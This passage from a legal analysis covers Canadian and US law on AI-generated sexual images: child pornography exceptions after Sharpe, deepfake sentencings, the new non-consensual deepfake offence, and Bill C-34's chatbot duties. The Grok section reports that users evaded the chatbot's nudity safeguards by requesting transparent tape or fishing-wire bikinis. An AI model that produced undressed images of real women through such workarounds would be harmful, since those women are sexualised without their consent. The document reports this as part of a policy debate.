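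The government in effect argued that Parliament must ban a large amount of harmless material to catch a small amount that might be dangerous. McLachlin conceded that a private drawing could reach someone who would use it to harm a child. But no child is exploited when a person draws from imagination, and the drawing is unlikely to change its maker's attitudes much, because the idea was already the maker's own. She thought that a ban on possessing such material "regulates expression where it borders on thought", and that the harm to expression outweighed the slight benefit to children.

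The exceptions cover making the material as well as possessing it, since otherwise a person could lawfully keep a drawing but go to prison for having drawn it. They do not protect anyone who publishes the material or intends to share it. The accused must point to facts that support an exception, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it does not apply.

### An image made on a company's server

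*R. v. Sharpe and the Defence of Artistic Merit* says the case was argued and resolved largely as a privacy issue. The judges were thinking of diaries, sketches and home videos. Using a commercial image generator may feel just as private, but the company that runs it has helped make the picture and may keep a copy.

McLachlin described the first exception in Sharpe as protecting thoughts expressed "through the efforts of a single individual". The user would argue that a model is a tool like a camera, whose manufacturer does not help to create each photograph, and that Sharpe does not require artists to make their own materials. But a model contributes much more than a pencil does, because it supplies faces, poses and settings learned from other people's pictures.

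Her reasons for the exception also fit AI images less well. She could be confident that nobody exploited a child to produce a drawing, but a user cannot know whether a model learned from photographs of abuse. She thought a drawing would barely affect its maker because he had already imagined it. Someone who types ten words and receives fifty detailed pictures may see many things he had not imagined, so they could influence him much as a stranger's pictures would. A court is unlikely to extend the exception to a photorealistic image of a child that a model generated from a short prompt.

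But a rule that any help from a model defeats the exception would be too strict. If a sixteen-year-old writes about a sexual experience in her diary and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, she is still the author in every sense that mattered to McLachlin. A court would probably have to ask how much of the content came from the user, which may be difficult to prove.

The requirement that the accused alone must hold the material creates a separate problem. A provider may store prompts and images, scan them automatically and let employees review some of them. If the provider can open the file, it is hard to say that the user alone holds it. The user could reply that he never intended to show anyone the picture, and that renting storage is like keeping a diary in a bank's deposit box. But a bank does not read the diary, so a closer comparison may be a roll of film sent to a laboratory, where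 staff see the photographs as they develop them. Running a model on a home computer would remove the provider's access but leave the dispute about who created the image.

The second exception will seldom help the accused, because it covers a "recording" of sexual activity and a generated image usually records nothing. The narrow meaning of that word helped a man in R v MSK who had made fake nudes of adults, but under this exception it would work against the accused. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate also fails the consent requirement, since she neither took part in sexual activity nor agreed to a picture of it.

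### Two sentencings for deepfakes of children

Canadian judges have already sentenced people for making sexual deepfakes of children. In *R. c. Larouche* (2023), Judge Benoit Gagnon of the Cour du Québec sentenced Steven Larouche, who had pleaded guilty to possessing more than 545,000 files of child pornography, making some of them available to others, and using deepfake technology to produce more than 86,000 files. Press reports describe the deepfakes as at least seven videos.

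The prosecution sought thirteen years in prison for Larouche, reduced to ten so that the total would not be excessive. The defence proposed five, partly because of the technology he had used. He received eight years in total, according to paNOW's *Quebec man sentenced to prison for creating AI-generated, synthetic child pornography* (2023). Global News' *Quebec man gets prison time for creating AI-generated child pornography* reports that more than three of those years were for the deepfakes.

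Larouche told a sexologist that he felt his crime was victimless because he had never met the children. Judge Gagnon had statements from several people whose childhood abuse appeared in the collection. One wrote that he had got over the abuse but could not get over people still watching and enjoying it. Larouche later acknowledged in court that the children were real victims, including those in files he had altered. The judge refused to treat people who modify existing images of abuse as "mere tinkerers" (the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's translation) or to be lenient towards them.

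The case also gives some idea of the work such collections create. Two specialised provincial police investigators worked full time on the files for several weeks, and their unit had to set up a computer process to check them. But most of the files were not deepfakes, so the case does not show how much time synthetic material wastes.

R v Legault, a 2024 decision from British Columbia, was also a sentencing after a guilty plea. In R v MSK, Judge Duffy cited Larouche and Legault as confirming that "visual representation" in the child pornography law covers deepfakes. The two cases are weak authority on what else the offence covers or whether it is constitutional, because a guilty plea removes the need to argue those points. Larouche's videos placed one person's face on another's body, so his case is also a poor guide to pictures of an entirely invented child. He could not easily have used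 the exception for self-created work either, since other people had filmed the abuse.

### Ashcroft, Anderegg and the American home

A year after Sharpe, the US Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result in Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition (2002). Congress had extended the federal ban on child pornography to images that only appeared to show a minor, and a trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the change. The Court struck down the extension. In 1982 it had allowed governments to ban child pornography because producers abuse children to make it, but it said a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

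The American government made several of the arguments that had succeeded in Canada. It said abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, and Justice Kennedy answered that they could also use cartoons, video games and sweets. It said the images might encourage viewers to offend, and he replied that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech. On the market argument, he thought convincing virtual images might replace real ones, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if they could use computer-generated images instead. He also rejected the argument that the government could ban lawful images to make it easier to prosecute people over unlawful ones.

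The challengers in Ashcroft had not contested a separate provision on altering pictures of real children, so the decision does not protect a deepfake like Larouche's. In 2003 Congress passed a law against obscene depictions of children being abused, which applies even if the child does not exist. It relies on the rule that obscenity falls outside the First Amendment. But under Stanley v Georgia (1969), a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The US Supreme Court later refused to extend that protection to pornography made with real children.

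United States v Anderegg tests whether Stanley protects images made with AI. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist, distributing some and sending them to a teenage boy. In February 2025 a federal trial judge dismissed the possession charge because, under Stanley, the government could not punish private possession of this material at home. He left in place the charges of producing obscene material, distributing it and sending it to a minor. Prosecutors appealed to the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in only three states.

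The American rule on possession depends on whether the child was real and where the accused kept the image. In Canada, it is an offence to download a stranger's picture of an invented child and keep it, even at home. The person who drew the picture may be exempt, but only if he keeps it to himself.

### The bestiality offence, step by step

An offence that came into force on 18 July 2026 raises many of these problems. It prohibits distributing depictions of bestiality, including deepfakes, and can apply even if neither the person nor the animal is real. The maximum sentence is five years when prosecutors use the more serious of two procedures, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026). Such depictions already counted as obscenity, with a maximum sentence of two years, but the Department knows of no obscenity case that involved them.

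The offence plainly limits expression, because it bans images for what they show. The limit is probably also prescribed by law, because "bestiality" gives a judge much more guidance than "undue exploitation of sex", although people may argue about unusual cases.

The government then needs a pressing and substantial purpose. Under Butler, disgust alone is not a valid reason, even though most Canadians probably find this material disgusting. The Department lists the offence among measures to keep children safe from predators. The government could also say it wants to discourage the abuse of animals and to stop the spread of material that presents cruelty or degradation as normal. A court would very likely accept any of these purposes if Parliament had it in mind in 2026.

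For genuine recordings, the rational connection is easy to show. Someone abused an animal, and perhaps a person, to make the film, so a smaller market should mean less abuse. That reasoning does not apply to a wholly synthetic video. The government would have to argue that realistic fakes make the conduct seem acceptable, that abusers can use them to groom children, or that police cannot tell them from genuine recordings. These resemble arguments the Court accepted in Sharpe, and "reasoned apprehension of harm" is a low standard. Research on pornography's effects barely covers this kind of material, so the government would rely mostly on inference.

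On minimal impairment, the government's best point is that the offence concerns distribution, so it does not reach a person who makes such an image and keeps it private. The ban also covers one narrow subject and leaves nearly all sexual expression alone, including most of Butler's middle category.

A challenger would begin with the rest of the Act, which clarifies that the existing offence of giving sexually explicit material to a child covers depictions of bestiality. That offence deals with grooming more directly than a general ban does. In Sharpe, McLachlin said the key question is what a new restriction achieves beyond existing laws, although Parliament may use several laws against one problem. The government can argue that the absence of obscenity cases shows the old law was not working, while the challenger can argue that it shows there was little need for the law.

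Art could be the more serious difficulty. Painters have depicted the Greek myth of Leda and the swan for centuries, and a modern artist might use AI to make a photorealistic version. The artistic defence in obscenity law would protect a serious work. If the new offence covered the artist's version and had no similar defence, a court would probably interpret the offence narrowly or read in an exception, as McLachlin did.

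The prosecution also no longer has to show that the exploitation of sex is "undue", so a court has reason to look closely at Parliament's basis for banning everything the offence covers.

In the final balance, the benefit of banning wholly synthetic depictions is uncertain and may be small. The harm to expression is also small, since little of this material has anything to do with art, politics or the search for truth. A court would probably uphold the offence in most of its applications. It would be hardest to justify prosecuting an adult for sending an obviously fake clip to another adult who had asked for it. No animal suffered, the clip was unlikely to reach a child or mislead the police, and a five-year maximum is a heavy penalty for sending it.

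### Where Butler stops helping the state

Suppose Parliament made it a crime to create degrading sexual images of invented adults, even for private use. A man who typed a description into a model on his own computer, looked at the picture and deleted it a week later could go to prison.

The government could still state a valid purpose, since Sopinka accepted the protection of women's equality as one. It might also establish a rational connection by arguing that a man who generates degrading images every night may come to think differently about women, even if he shows the images to no one. McLachlin doubted that people change their own attitudes by drawing what they have already imagined, but that doubt is weaker when a model supplies most of the detail. The research on degrading material is thin, but it might be enough to support a reasoned apprehension of harm.

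The government's case is much weaker at minimal impairment. Sopinka's first reason would still hold, because the law would not ban ordinary erotica. The second would hold only if Parliament protected artists, including their drafts and failed experiments. The third, Parliament's failure to find better words, would not apply to a new statute. The fourth was that the offence did not extend to private use, but this law would.

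Banning only distribution is also an obvious milder measure, but Sopinka did not address it in his reply to the interveners. He rejected proposals to let the trade continue under restrictions, and he described the obscenity law's role as controlling "the dissemination of the very images" that contribute to hostile attitudes, which a ban limited to distribution already does.

Suppose 100 people privately generate degrading images and 5 of them later post the images online. A distribution offence would cover those 5, while a ban on creation would cover all 100. The government would therefore have to justify the wider ban by the images' effects on the other 95 and on anyone they might then mistreat. Police would also need to find those 95, probably by searching home computers or obtaining providers' records of users' prompts.

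The government might answer that posting an image takes one click, so waiting for distribution means acting too late. This argument is strong when the image shows a real person who would be humiliated by a leak. It is weaker for an invented person, since the harm would come from strangers seeing the picture, and the state can punish whoever posts it. Parliament could also prohibit possession for the purpose of distribution, as the obscenity law already does.

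The final balance would be harder still for the government. Sopinka counted profit against pornography, but there is none if the user runs the model himself. McLachlin counted privacy in favour of expression, and here it is at its strongest. Sharpe concerned the protection of children, and the government had clear evidence about grooming and production, but it still could not justify punishing people for drawings they made from imagination and kept for themselves. It would be odd if the state could imprison someone for the equivalent picture of an adult, where the evidence of harm is weaker.

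The best reply is that a generated image is not really self-created, so the comparison with drawings fails. A court might well accept this for images of children. But Sharpe's exceptions limit a ban that the Court had already found justified in general, largely because of harm to children. No court has found a ban on privately possessing degrading images of adults justified, so the government would still have to justify one even if the user could not claim the exception for drawings.

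The same reasoning affects the question Sopinka left open about subsection (1), which already prohibits making obscene material. In Sharpe, McLachlin applied the rule that judges should prefer a constitutional reading of a statute to an unconstitutional one. If prosecutors charged the man who deleted his picture after a week, a court could apply that rule and read "makes" to cover only people who create obscene material for others to see.

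## Sexual deepfakes of identifiable adults

A sexual deepfake can harm the woman it shows even if it changes nobody's attitude to women in general. Parliament made it a crime to share one without her consent through Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, which received Royal Assent on 18 June 2026. Most of the Act, including the deepfake provisions, came into force on 18 July. The Act rewrote section 162.1 of the Criminal Code, whose older wording had led judges to acquit the men accused in NK and MSK.

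### What the prosecution must prove

The current text of the section appears in the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code*. To convict someone of sharing a sexual deepfake, the prosecution must prove five elements:

1. Identifiable person: the image shows a real person whom others could identify.
2. Sexual content: the person appears nude, "nearly nude", exposing their sexual organs or taking part in explicit sexual activity.
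3. Realism: the depiction is "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person".
4. Sharing: the accused knowingly published, sent, sold or advertised the image, or otherwise made it available.
5. Lack of consent: the person did not agree to the sharing, and the accused knew this or was reckless about it, meaning that he saw the risk and went ahead anyway.

The image must also be made by "electronic or mechanical means", which expressly include AI software, so a pencil drawing is outside the definition. The relevant consent is to sharing the image. A woman who lets her boyfriend generate a nude of her for himself has not consented to his posting it.

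None of the verbs in the section covers making an image, so someone who creates a deepfake and keeps it to himself does not commit this offence.

A separate offence covers threats to share an intimate image, if the person making the threat means to intimidate or to be taken seriously. The offence does not require a demand for money or anything else. The section does not specify whether the image must already exist when the person makes the threat, which could matter now that people can produce one in seconds.

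The maximum sentence for sharing is ten years in prison, up from five, and the maximum for threats is also ten, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16* (2026). Prosecutors can choose a less serious procedure with much lower penalties. The maximum rises to fourteen years if the accused knew, or should have known, that the image was made during or just after an aggravated sexual assault on the person shown. This will seldom apply to a deepfake, because the person shown was usually not present when it was made.

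An accused person has a defence if sharing the image served the public good and went no further than the public good required. The judge decides, as a question of law, whether the conduct served the public good. The accused's motives are irrelevant.

M.S.K.'s pictures of his former schoolmates would very likely meet the new definition, because the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia found that a viewer could not easily tell that the bodies were fake. A defendant could also no longer rely on the naked body being somebody else's, which was the main reason for the acquittal in NK.

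### Grok and the "nearly nude" amendment

The bill the government introduced in December 2025 covered only deepfakes of people who were nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. Within weeks, users of the social media platform X were asking its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress women in ordinary photographs, and the results appeared publicly on the platform. Grok had safeguards against full nudity, but *Are Grok's Fake Nudes Breaking Canadian Laws?* (Hyslop, 2026) reports that users got around them by requesting transparent tape or bikinis made of fishing wire. Some also asked for blood and bruises.

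Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to Bill C-16 as part of the government's response. But CFJC Today's *Federal bill criminalizing sexual deepfakes wouldn't cover X images* (2026) quoted Suzie Dunn, the law professor who had surveyed Canada's intimate-image laws, as saying the bill "would not actually address the majority" of Grok's images of adults. The women in those images were sexualised by their clothing and poses but not fully naked. X later limited image generation to paying subscribers and, Hyslop reports, stopped Grok from sexualising pictures of real people.

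On 29 April 2026, the House of Commons justice committee agreed to add "nearly nude" to the bill and to mention AI software by name. Andrew Lawton, a Conservative member, proposed both changes and credited the first to the National Association of Women and the Law. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois had objected to "nearly nude" in the voyeurism offence because nobody had defined it and anyone who goes to a beach meets people who are nearly nude (House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights, *Evidence*, 2026).

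In Fortin's beach example, the final text would make a fake picture a crime even where a real one is legal, if courts read "nearly nude" broadly. A man who posts an ordinary snapshot of a friend in a bikini on a crowded beach probably commits no offence, because a genuine recording counts as an intimate image only if the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If he posts a convincing AI picture of her in the same bikini on the same beach, the prosecution does not have to prove any expectation of privacy. A court could avoid this result by reading "nearly nude" together with the words around it, so that it covered see-through clothing but not normal swimwear.

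The House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights rejected a much broader amendment from Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party. Its *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) show that the amendment would have covered anyone shown in a "position or context that could reasonably be considered to be sexual", and would not have required the image to be realistic. A fake picture of a clothed woman in a suggestive pose, or covered in bruises, therefore remains outside the offence. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told Hyslop that these laws often cover only nudity because people share bikini and underwear pictures in many settings without wronging anyone.

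The committee also added a rule for removing images. Under the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-16* (2026), a court that finds a computer system holds an intimate image connected with this offence must order whoever controls the system to delete the image within 48 hours. The deadline runs from the court's order, so a victim may wait much longer after she complains. A government expert told the committee it was unclear whether the rule would speed up or slow down removals, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada tightens proposed deepfake law to cover 'nearly nude' AI images* (2026).

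### The Oakes test with a direct injury

No Canadian court appears to have ruled on whether the new definition complies with the Charter. The definition applies only to conduct since 18 July 2026, so few cases can have reached trial.

A challenger could easily show that the offence limits expression, because it bans images based on their content. The government accepted this in its Charter Statement, which the justice minister must prepare for every government bill. That statement, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-16* (2026), defends the limit in a few sentences. It compares the harm from deepfakes to that from genuine intimate images, and notes that the definition excludes fictitious people and unrealistic depictions. It also relies on the public good defence. The statement cites no research. It dates from February, two months before the committee added "nearly nude".

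The offence is almost certainly clear enough to be prescribed by law, and its purpose should also satisfy a court. Nathalie Levman, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, told senators that the offence rests on the premise that deepfakes cause the same type of injury to the person shown as real intimate images do. Preventing that injury is a specific aim that does not depend on disapproval of pornography.

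The deepfake offence differs most from Butler at the rational connection stage, because it does not depend on Butler's disputed theory of attitudinal harm. The victim is injured when other people see the image and by knowing that they can, whether or not any viewer later treats another woman badly. A woman whose colleagues have passed around a fake nude of her can testify about how it affected her, whereas nobody in Butler could have testified that a particular tape had made a particular man dangerous.

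Her testimony, together with the surveys of victims, would probably let the government prove the injury on the balance of probabilities. The government would need only a little deference from the court, mainly on whether criminal punishment will reduce the number of deepfakes. Dunn doubts that it will, and told Hyslop that criminal law has not necessarily reduced sexual violence in Canada. A court would still probably accept, as a matter of logic, that the threat of prison deters some people from sharing these images.

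At the minimal impairment stage, the government can point out that the offence still allows people to make images of invented adults, share deepfakes with the consent of the person shown, and draw cartoons. A challenger would reply that Parliament could have left the problem to the provinces, several of which let victims sue.

British Columbia has one of the broadest of these civil laws. Its definition covers a recording of someone who is, or "is depicted as", nude, nearly nude or engaged in a sexual act, "whether or not the image has been altered in any way". Without hiring a lawyer, victims can ask an online tribunal for up to $5,000 in damages and a fast order to remove the image. Lawyers disagree about which images the law covers. Dunn told Hyslop that it covers fake images as well as altered ones. David Fraser, a Canadian privacy lawyer, argues in *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw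 explicit deepfakes* (2026) that it does not cover images that a model generates from scratch. He cites the AI images of Taylor Swift that circulated online, which he recalls were not altered from any existing picture.

Manitoba's "reasonably convincing" test for false images avoids that dispute. In Nova Scotia, a bill introduced in September 2026 would extend protection to AI-made images and no longer require victims to prove that someone shared an image without their consent, according to *Nova Scotia to expand protections for people affected by AI-generated intimate images* (Fitzpatrick, 2026).

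These laws help victims, and Dunn says that most victims want the images taken down quickly more than they want a trial. But the criminal offence is still needed because coverage varies by province, a tribunal award has little effect on an offender who can't pay it, and a victim may need the police to identify an anonymous poster. The government would have a harder time defending a long sentence for a minor case. The ten-year maximum is five times the maximum for obscenity, although judges reserve maximum sentences for the worst offenders.

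At the final balancing stage, the benefit to victims is concrete, and most sexual deepfakes have little to do with politics, art or the search for truth. A court would very likely uphold the offence as it applies to a man who posts a fake nude of his former girlfriend.

### Political satire

Soon after the government introduced the bill, David Fraser argued that a court might strike down the new definition because the public good defence was too narrow to protect political commentary. People already use AI images for such commentary, he wrote, and some of those images show body parts or sexual acts. His argument is stronger now that the committee's amendment has extended the offence to images of people who are only nearly nude.

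A satirist might, for example, generate a photorealistic video of a health minister walking naked through a crowded emergency room while officials admire his suit. Anyone who knows the story of the emperor's new clothes will understand the point. Unless the minister's body looks unreal, the video seems to fit the definition, because he is identifiable, appears nude and did not consent.

The government's main reply is that the realism threshold protects satire. Levman told the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs (*Evidence*, 2026) that without the threshold, the offence might apply to satirical cartoons, which the Charter protects. That answers the concern about cartoons but not the one about the video. In response to worries about victims, Levman also assured the senators that a fantastical background makes no difference, because the test is whether the person looks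 real. This means that an absurd setting would not protect a satirist either.

The public good defence may be broader than David Fraser feared. The Charter Statement's example is someone sending an image to the police, which does little to help a satirist. But when McLachlin considered a public good defence in Sharpe, she accepted an old definition that includes literature, art and other matters of general interest. Political satire fits that definition reasonably well. Since the maker's motives are irrelevant, a judge would have to consider what the video contributed to public debate. The satirist would also have to show that the nudity went no further than the joke required, and judges are not especially well placed to decide that.

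Parliament could have written an express exception. In the same month, it passed the Strong and Free Elections Act, which bans sophisticated deepfakes of political figures but exempts parody and satire (Nichols, 2026, *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*). A challenger would argue that this proves a milder law was available.

A parody exemption makes more sense in election law than in a law against sexual deepfakes. If a political deepfake is dangerous because it misleads voters, a parody that nobody believes does little damage. But a sexual image can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is a joke. Many people who share deepfakes of classmates or colleagues would probably claim to be joking, so a blanket exemption for satire could leave those victims unprotected. The exemption could be limited to public figures and matters of public interest, but women in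 politics are among the people whom sexual deepfakes may drive out of public life.

The satirist also has other ways to make the same point, such as a drawing of the naked minister or a video with an obviously artificial body. The offence prohibits only the version that could pass for a real recording. That is a real loss, because realism gives such videos part of their force, but it is a smaller loss than a ban on mocking the minister would be.

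A court that took the satire problem seriously would probably interpret the public good defence generously or read in a narrow exception, as McLachlin did in Sharpe, and leave the rest of the offence in place. Until a court does so, some satirists may censor themselves to avoid the risk of prosecution.

A case already before the courts could clarify how the public good defence applies to publishers. In September 2026, Halifax police charged the managing editor of Frank Magazine under section 162.1 over an intimate image the magazine allegedly published online, according to Haligonia's *Police charge man for publication of intimate image*. The charge is unproven, and police did not describe the image as a deepfake. The complaint dates from July 2025, so the older definition applies. But Bill C-16 did not change the wording of the defence, so a ruling on it would matter for deepfakes too.

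### Obvious fakes and labels

Victims' advocates think the realism threshold makes the offence too narrow, though satirists may find the offence too broad. On 16 June 2026, two days before the bill became law, Senator Paula Simons moved to delete the threshold. She quoted LEAF's example of a lifelike deepfake in which a single detail, such as a unicorn horn, shows that the picture is false. The Canadian Bar Association had also warned that the definition would miss distressing images that were impossible or unrealistic. Simons saw no significant difference for free speech between a photorealistic image and an obvious fake, if the person is clearly identifiable.

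Levman replied that the threshold was less demanding than some people thought. The test is whether a reasonable observer would think the depiction of the person looked real, a standard that courts already use for material depicting children. She said the offence was intended to cover Grok's pictures, even though the software only estimates what a woman's body looks like. The committee defeated the motion. Simons had acknowledged that the timetable made any amendment difficult.

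Levman's explanation covers a realistic woman in outer space, but not quite the unicorn horn. The horn is on the woman's head, so it is part of how the picture depicts her, not part of the background. A court might say that a reasonable observer would still take the rest of the image for a recording, but any genuine doubt about the wording would favour the accused.

Simons has a good argument about dignity, because an image can degrade a person even if it fools nobody. Damage to reputation depends more on viewers believing the image, or at least wondering whether it is real. The threshold therefore leaves some real injuries unpunished. It also excludes drawings and caricature from the offence, which a court would count in the government's favour at minimal impairment. If Parliament later removed the threshold, the government would still have a strong case about injury, but it would need a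 better justification for restricting satire.

A label such as "AI-generated" raises a similar problem, because a viewer who reads it is unlikely to be fooled. The prosecution would answer that the statutory test applies to "the depiction", and a caption is not part of it. That reading seems better, because otherwise anyone could avoid the offence by adding a caption, which the next person to share the picture could leave out. A large watermark across the woman's body is a harder case, since it is part of the image.

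### Images that nobody shares

*No charges for Alberta sheriff found with intimate AI images of co-workers* (Patterson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a peace officer would not face criminal charges for using AI to create intimate images of women, including colleagues, without their consent. Whatever the reasons for that decision, section 162.1 would not apply even today to someone who made such images and showed them to nobody.

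Gazan tried to change this in April by adding "makes" to the offence. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights rejected the change after a discussion held mostly on a matching proposal for the new bestiality offence. Fortin objected that the bill did not define production. Anthony Housefather, a Liberal member, thought the proposal would raise a Charter problem because it had no exception for personal use. Levman also relied on Sharpe, and said that officials were working with the provinces to gather the evidence needed to justify a full ban. Gazan asked what protection an adult would have, but the committee voted without answering her, according to its records.

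Sharpe is a weaker obstacle than this exchange suggests, because its exception for self-created works assumes that making them exploits nobody. A deepfake uses a real woman's face, usually taken from her own photographs. Unlike an invented woman, she has an interest in the image from the moment it exists.

Other governments have acted on that reasoning. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) reports that England and Wales made it an offence in 2025 to create or request an intimate image of someone without consent. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try the offence. The Australian state of Victoria allows up to three years in prison for producing or distributing sexual deepfakes. South Korea allows up to seven years for creating them and up to three for possessing or watching them.

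A Canadian government could defend a ban on creating sexual deepfakes by arguing that a private image can leak, and that no court can fully undo the damage once it spreads. It could also argue that a woman who finds a folder of deepfakes of herself on a colleague's phone has been injured even if he never sent them to anyone. But many private images will never be discovered, and police would again have to search people's private devices to enforce the ban.

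The argument for banning private deepfakes of real adults is much stronger than the argument for banning images of invented adults, but the government would have to rely more on risk than it does for deepfakes that people share. Evidence about how often private deepfakes leak, or how often their makers later use them to harass someone, would considerably strengthen the government's case, as would a lower maximum sentence. An offence like the one in England and Wales, limited to realistic images of real people, would be easier to justify than adding "makes" to an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

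## Duties on AI companies to prevent or block output

In Butler, the prosecution began only after a shop had put its tapes on sale. Prosecutors chose the charges, defence lawyers answered them, and a judge assessed the films. A duty to prevent or block output instead requires an AI company to decide in advance what its model may produce. The company usually does this by training the model to refuse some requests and using software to screen prompts and outputs. No judge sees a picture before the company blocks it, and often nobody sees it afterwards.

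A prosecutor has to prove obscenity beyond reasonable doubt, so a borderline film stays legal. But a provider that can be penalised for letting unlawful images through, and not for refusing lawful ones, has good reason to block anything borderline. Its software also has little information about the facts that often decide whether an image is lawful, such as whether the woman in it consented or whether the picture belongs to a larger work of art.

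A provider duty is less severe than a criminal offence in other respects. It doesn't expose users to prison for typing a forbidden prompt, and courts tend to defer more to regulation than to criminal offences. The duty still limits expression under section 2(b), whether the speaker is the user or the provider.

### What Bill C-34 would require

Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would enact a Digital Safety Act covering large social media services and large AI chatbots. It lists seven kinds of "harmful content", two of which are sexual. One is material that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor. The other is intimate content communicated without consent, including sexual deepfakes, defined in much the same words as in section 162.1 of the Criminal Code. The remaining five concern self-harm, bullying, hatred, violence and terrorism.

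Obscenity is not on the list, so the bill would not require anyone to block a degrading sexual image of an invented adult. A regulator might try to treat such an image as content that foments hatred of women, but under the bill, content does not express hatred solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". Parliament would therefore need different legislation to impose a duty based on Butler's theory of attitudinal harm.

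The duties depend on the type of service:

| Duty | Social media services | Chatbot services |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk that users encounter harmful content | Yes, but the duty does not require measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression | Yes, without that qualification |
| Take down child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, normally within 24 hours | Yes | No |
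| Label realistic synthetic images | Yes, where reasonable | No |
| Check users' ages if the service gives access to pornographic images | Yes | Yes |
| Keep people under 16 from having accounts | Yes, for services that cabinet names, unless the regulator exempts them | No |

The qualification about expression is weaker than Legal 500's summary of the bill suggests. It means only that the duty does not require excessive measures, and it does not stop a company from adopting them. The qualification also appears in the duties on social media services and in the rules on age checks, but not in the chatbot duty to reduce harmful content. That omission is hard to explain, because a chatbot's refusal can prevent a picture or story from being created.

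The chatbot duty also goes further than the criminal law on deepfakes. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody does not commit the offence in section 162.1. But if he asks a large chatbot for the picture, the chatbot would be communicating harmful content to a user, and its operator would have to take adequate measures against that. The bill exempts private messaging on social media but not conversations with a chatbot. It would therefore restrict some private creation without making the user a criminal.

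Some of the most harmful tools may fall outside this duty. To qualify as a chatbot service, a system must converse in natural language and be able to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. A website where someone uploads a photograph and clicks a button to remove the clothes probably does neither. M.S.K. used this kind of tool on his former schoolmates. Cabinet could regulate such websites as another category of online service if they posed a significant risk to children, but then only the duties on child protection and transparency would apply. A model running on a home computer also falls outside the definition of a chatbot service, which requires a system to communicate over the internet.

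The bill does not mention filters. It provides that operators need not proactively search their services for harmful content, although regulations may require technology that stops users from uploading child sexual abuse material. A chatbot company might therefore argue that it need not scan every output. It would still have to reduce the risk, and training the model to refuse certain requests can produce the same mistakes as a filter.

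Regulations could also widen the chatbot duties. The bill lists several "harmful behaviours", such as posing as a human or manipulating users into emotional attachment, and lets the regulator add others. A future regulator might try to add degrading sexual role-play without a vote in Parliament. It would have to consider freedom of expression and equality, and a court could still review the regulation under section 1.

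### The regulator and the penalties

A new Digital Safety Commission, with three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet, would enforce the Act. The operator of each regulated service would give it a digital safety plan describing the service's risks and the steps being taken to address them. The Commission could order an operator to comply, or impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of the operator's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. Defying an order would be an offence, with a maximum fine of $20 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. An operator that showed due diligence would have a defence.

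Individuals would have uneven remedies. People could complain to the Commission about a sexual deepfake on social media after making their best efforts to resolve it with the company. Unless the Commission dismissed the complaint at an early stage, it would have to order the image taken offline while it decided. The person who posted the image could respond. Someone whose lawful request a chatbot had refused could send the Commission a submission, but would have no right to a decision.

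### Progress in Parliament and the Charter Statement

Bill C-34 is not yet law. Second reading debate began in the House of Commons on 21 October 2026, and the heritage committee started hearing witnesses in November. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. If the bill becomes law, cabinet will choose when each part takes effect.

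The government tabled its Charter Statement on 19 October. In it, the Department of Justice Canada identifies the main rights the bill engages: freedom of expression, liberty, protection against unreasonable search, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. The statement is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional, and the Department notes that amendments may raise new issues.

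The Department explains that the rights of people charged with offences can apply to a fine with a punitive purpose or effect, such as one out of proportion to what regulation requires. The bill states that the Commission's penalties are meant to promote compliance "and not to punish". A company facing a penalty of 3 percent of its worldwide revenue could still argue that the effect was punitive. If it succeeded, it could claim some of the protections of a criminal trial.

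### Objections from both sides

Civil liberties groups mostly fear that companies will block too much. The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group, supports protecting children online but argues that vague duties on harmful content and chatbots will encourage over-censorship. For adult sexual content, this complaint is only partly right. The definition of a non-consensual intimate image is fairly precise, and the vagueness is mainly in how much a company must do, since its measures need only be "adequate".

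Other critics object to how much the bill leaves to be decided later. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* points out that cabinet will decide which social media companies the bill covers. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts roughly 50 key decisions left to cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), he quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimate, the regulator could take 12 to 18 months or more to issue rules or guidance. Delegation does not by itself make the law too vague, since published regulations can count as law. But a court would find it hard to judge whether a duty to take "adequate" measures restricts expression too much before "adequate" has been defined.

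OpenMedia, a digital rights group, wants the bill amended rather than abandoned. Its director, Matt Hatfield, told the heritage committee in November that Parliament should make companies assess how their safety measures affect users' expression and privacy, and require the Commission to do the same, with written reasons, when it reviews plans or issues orders. Schuler explains in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the proposal stems from a concern that the cheapest way to make users safe is to strip away their expression and privacy.

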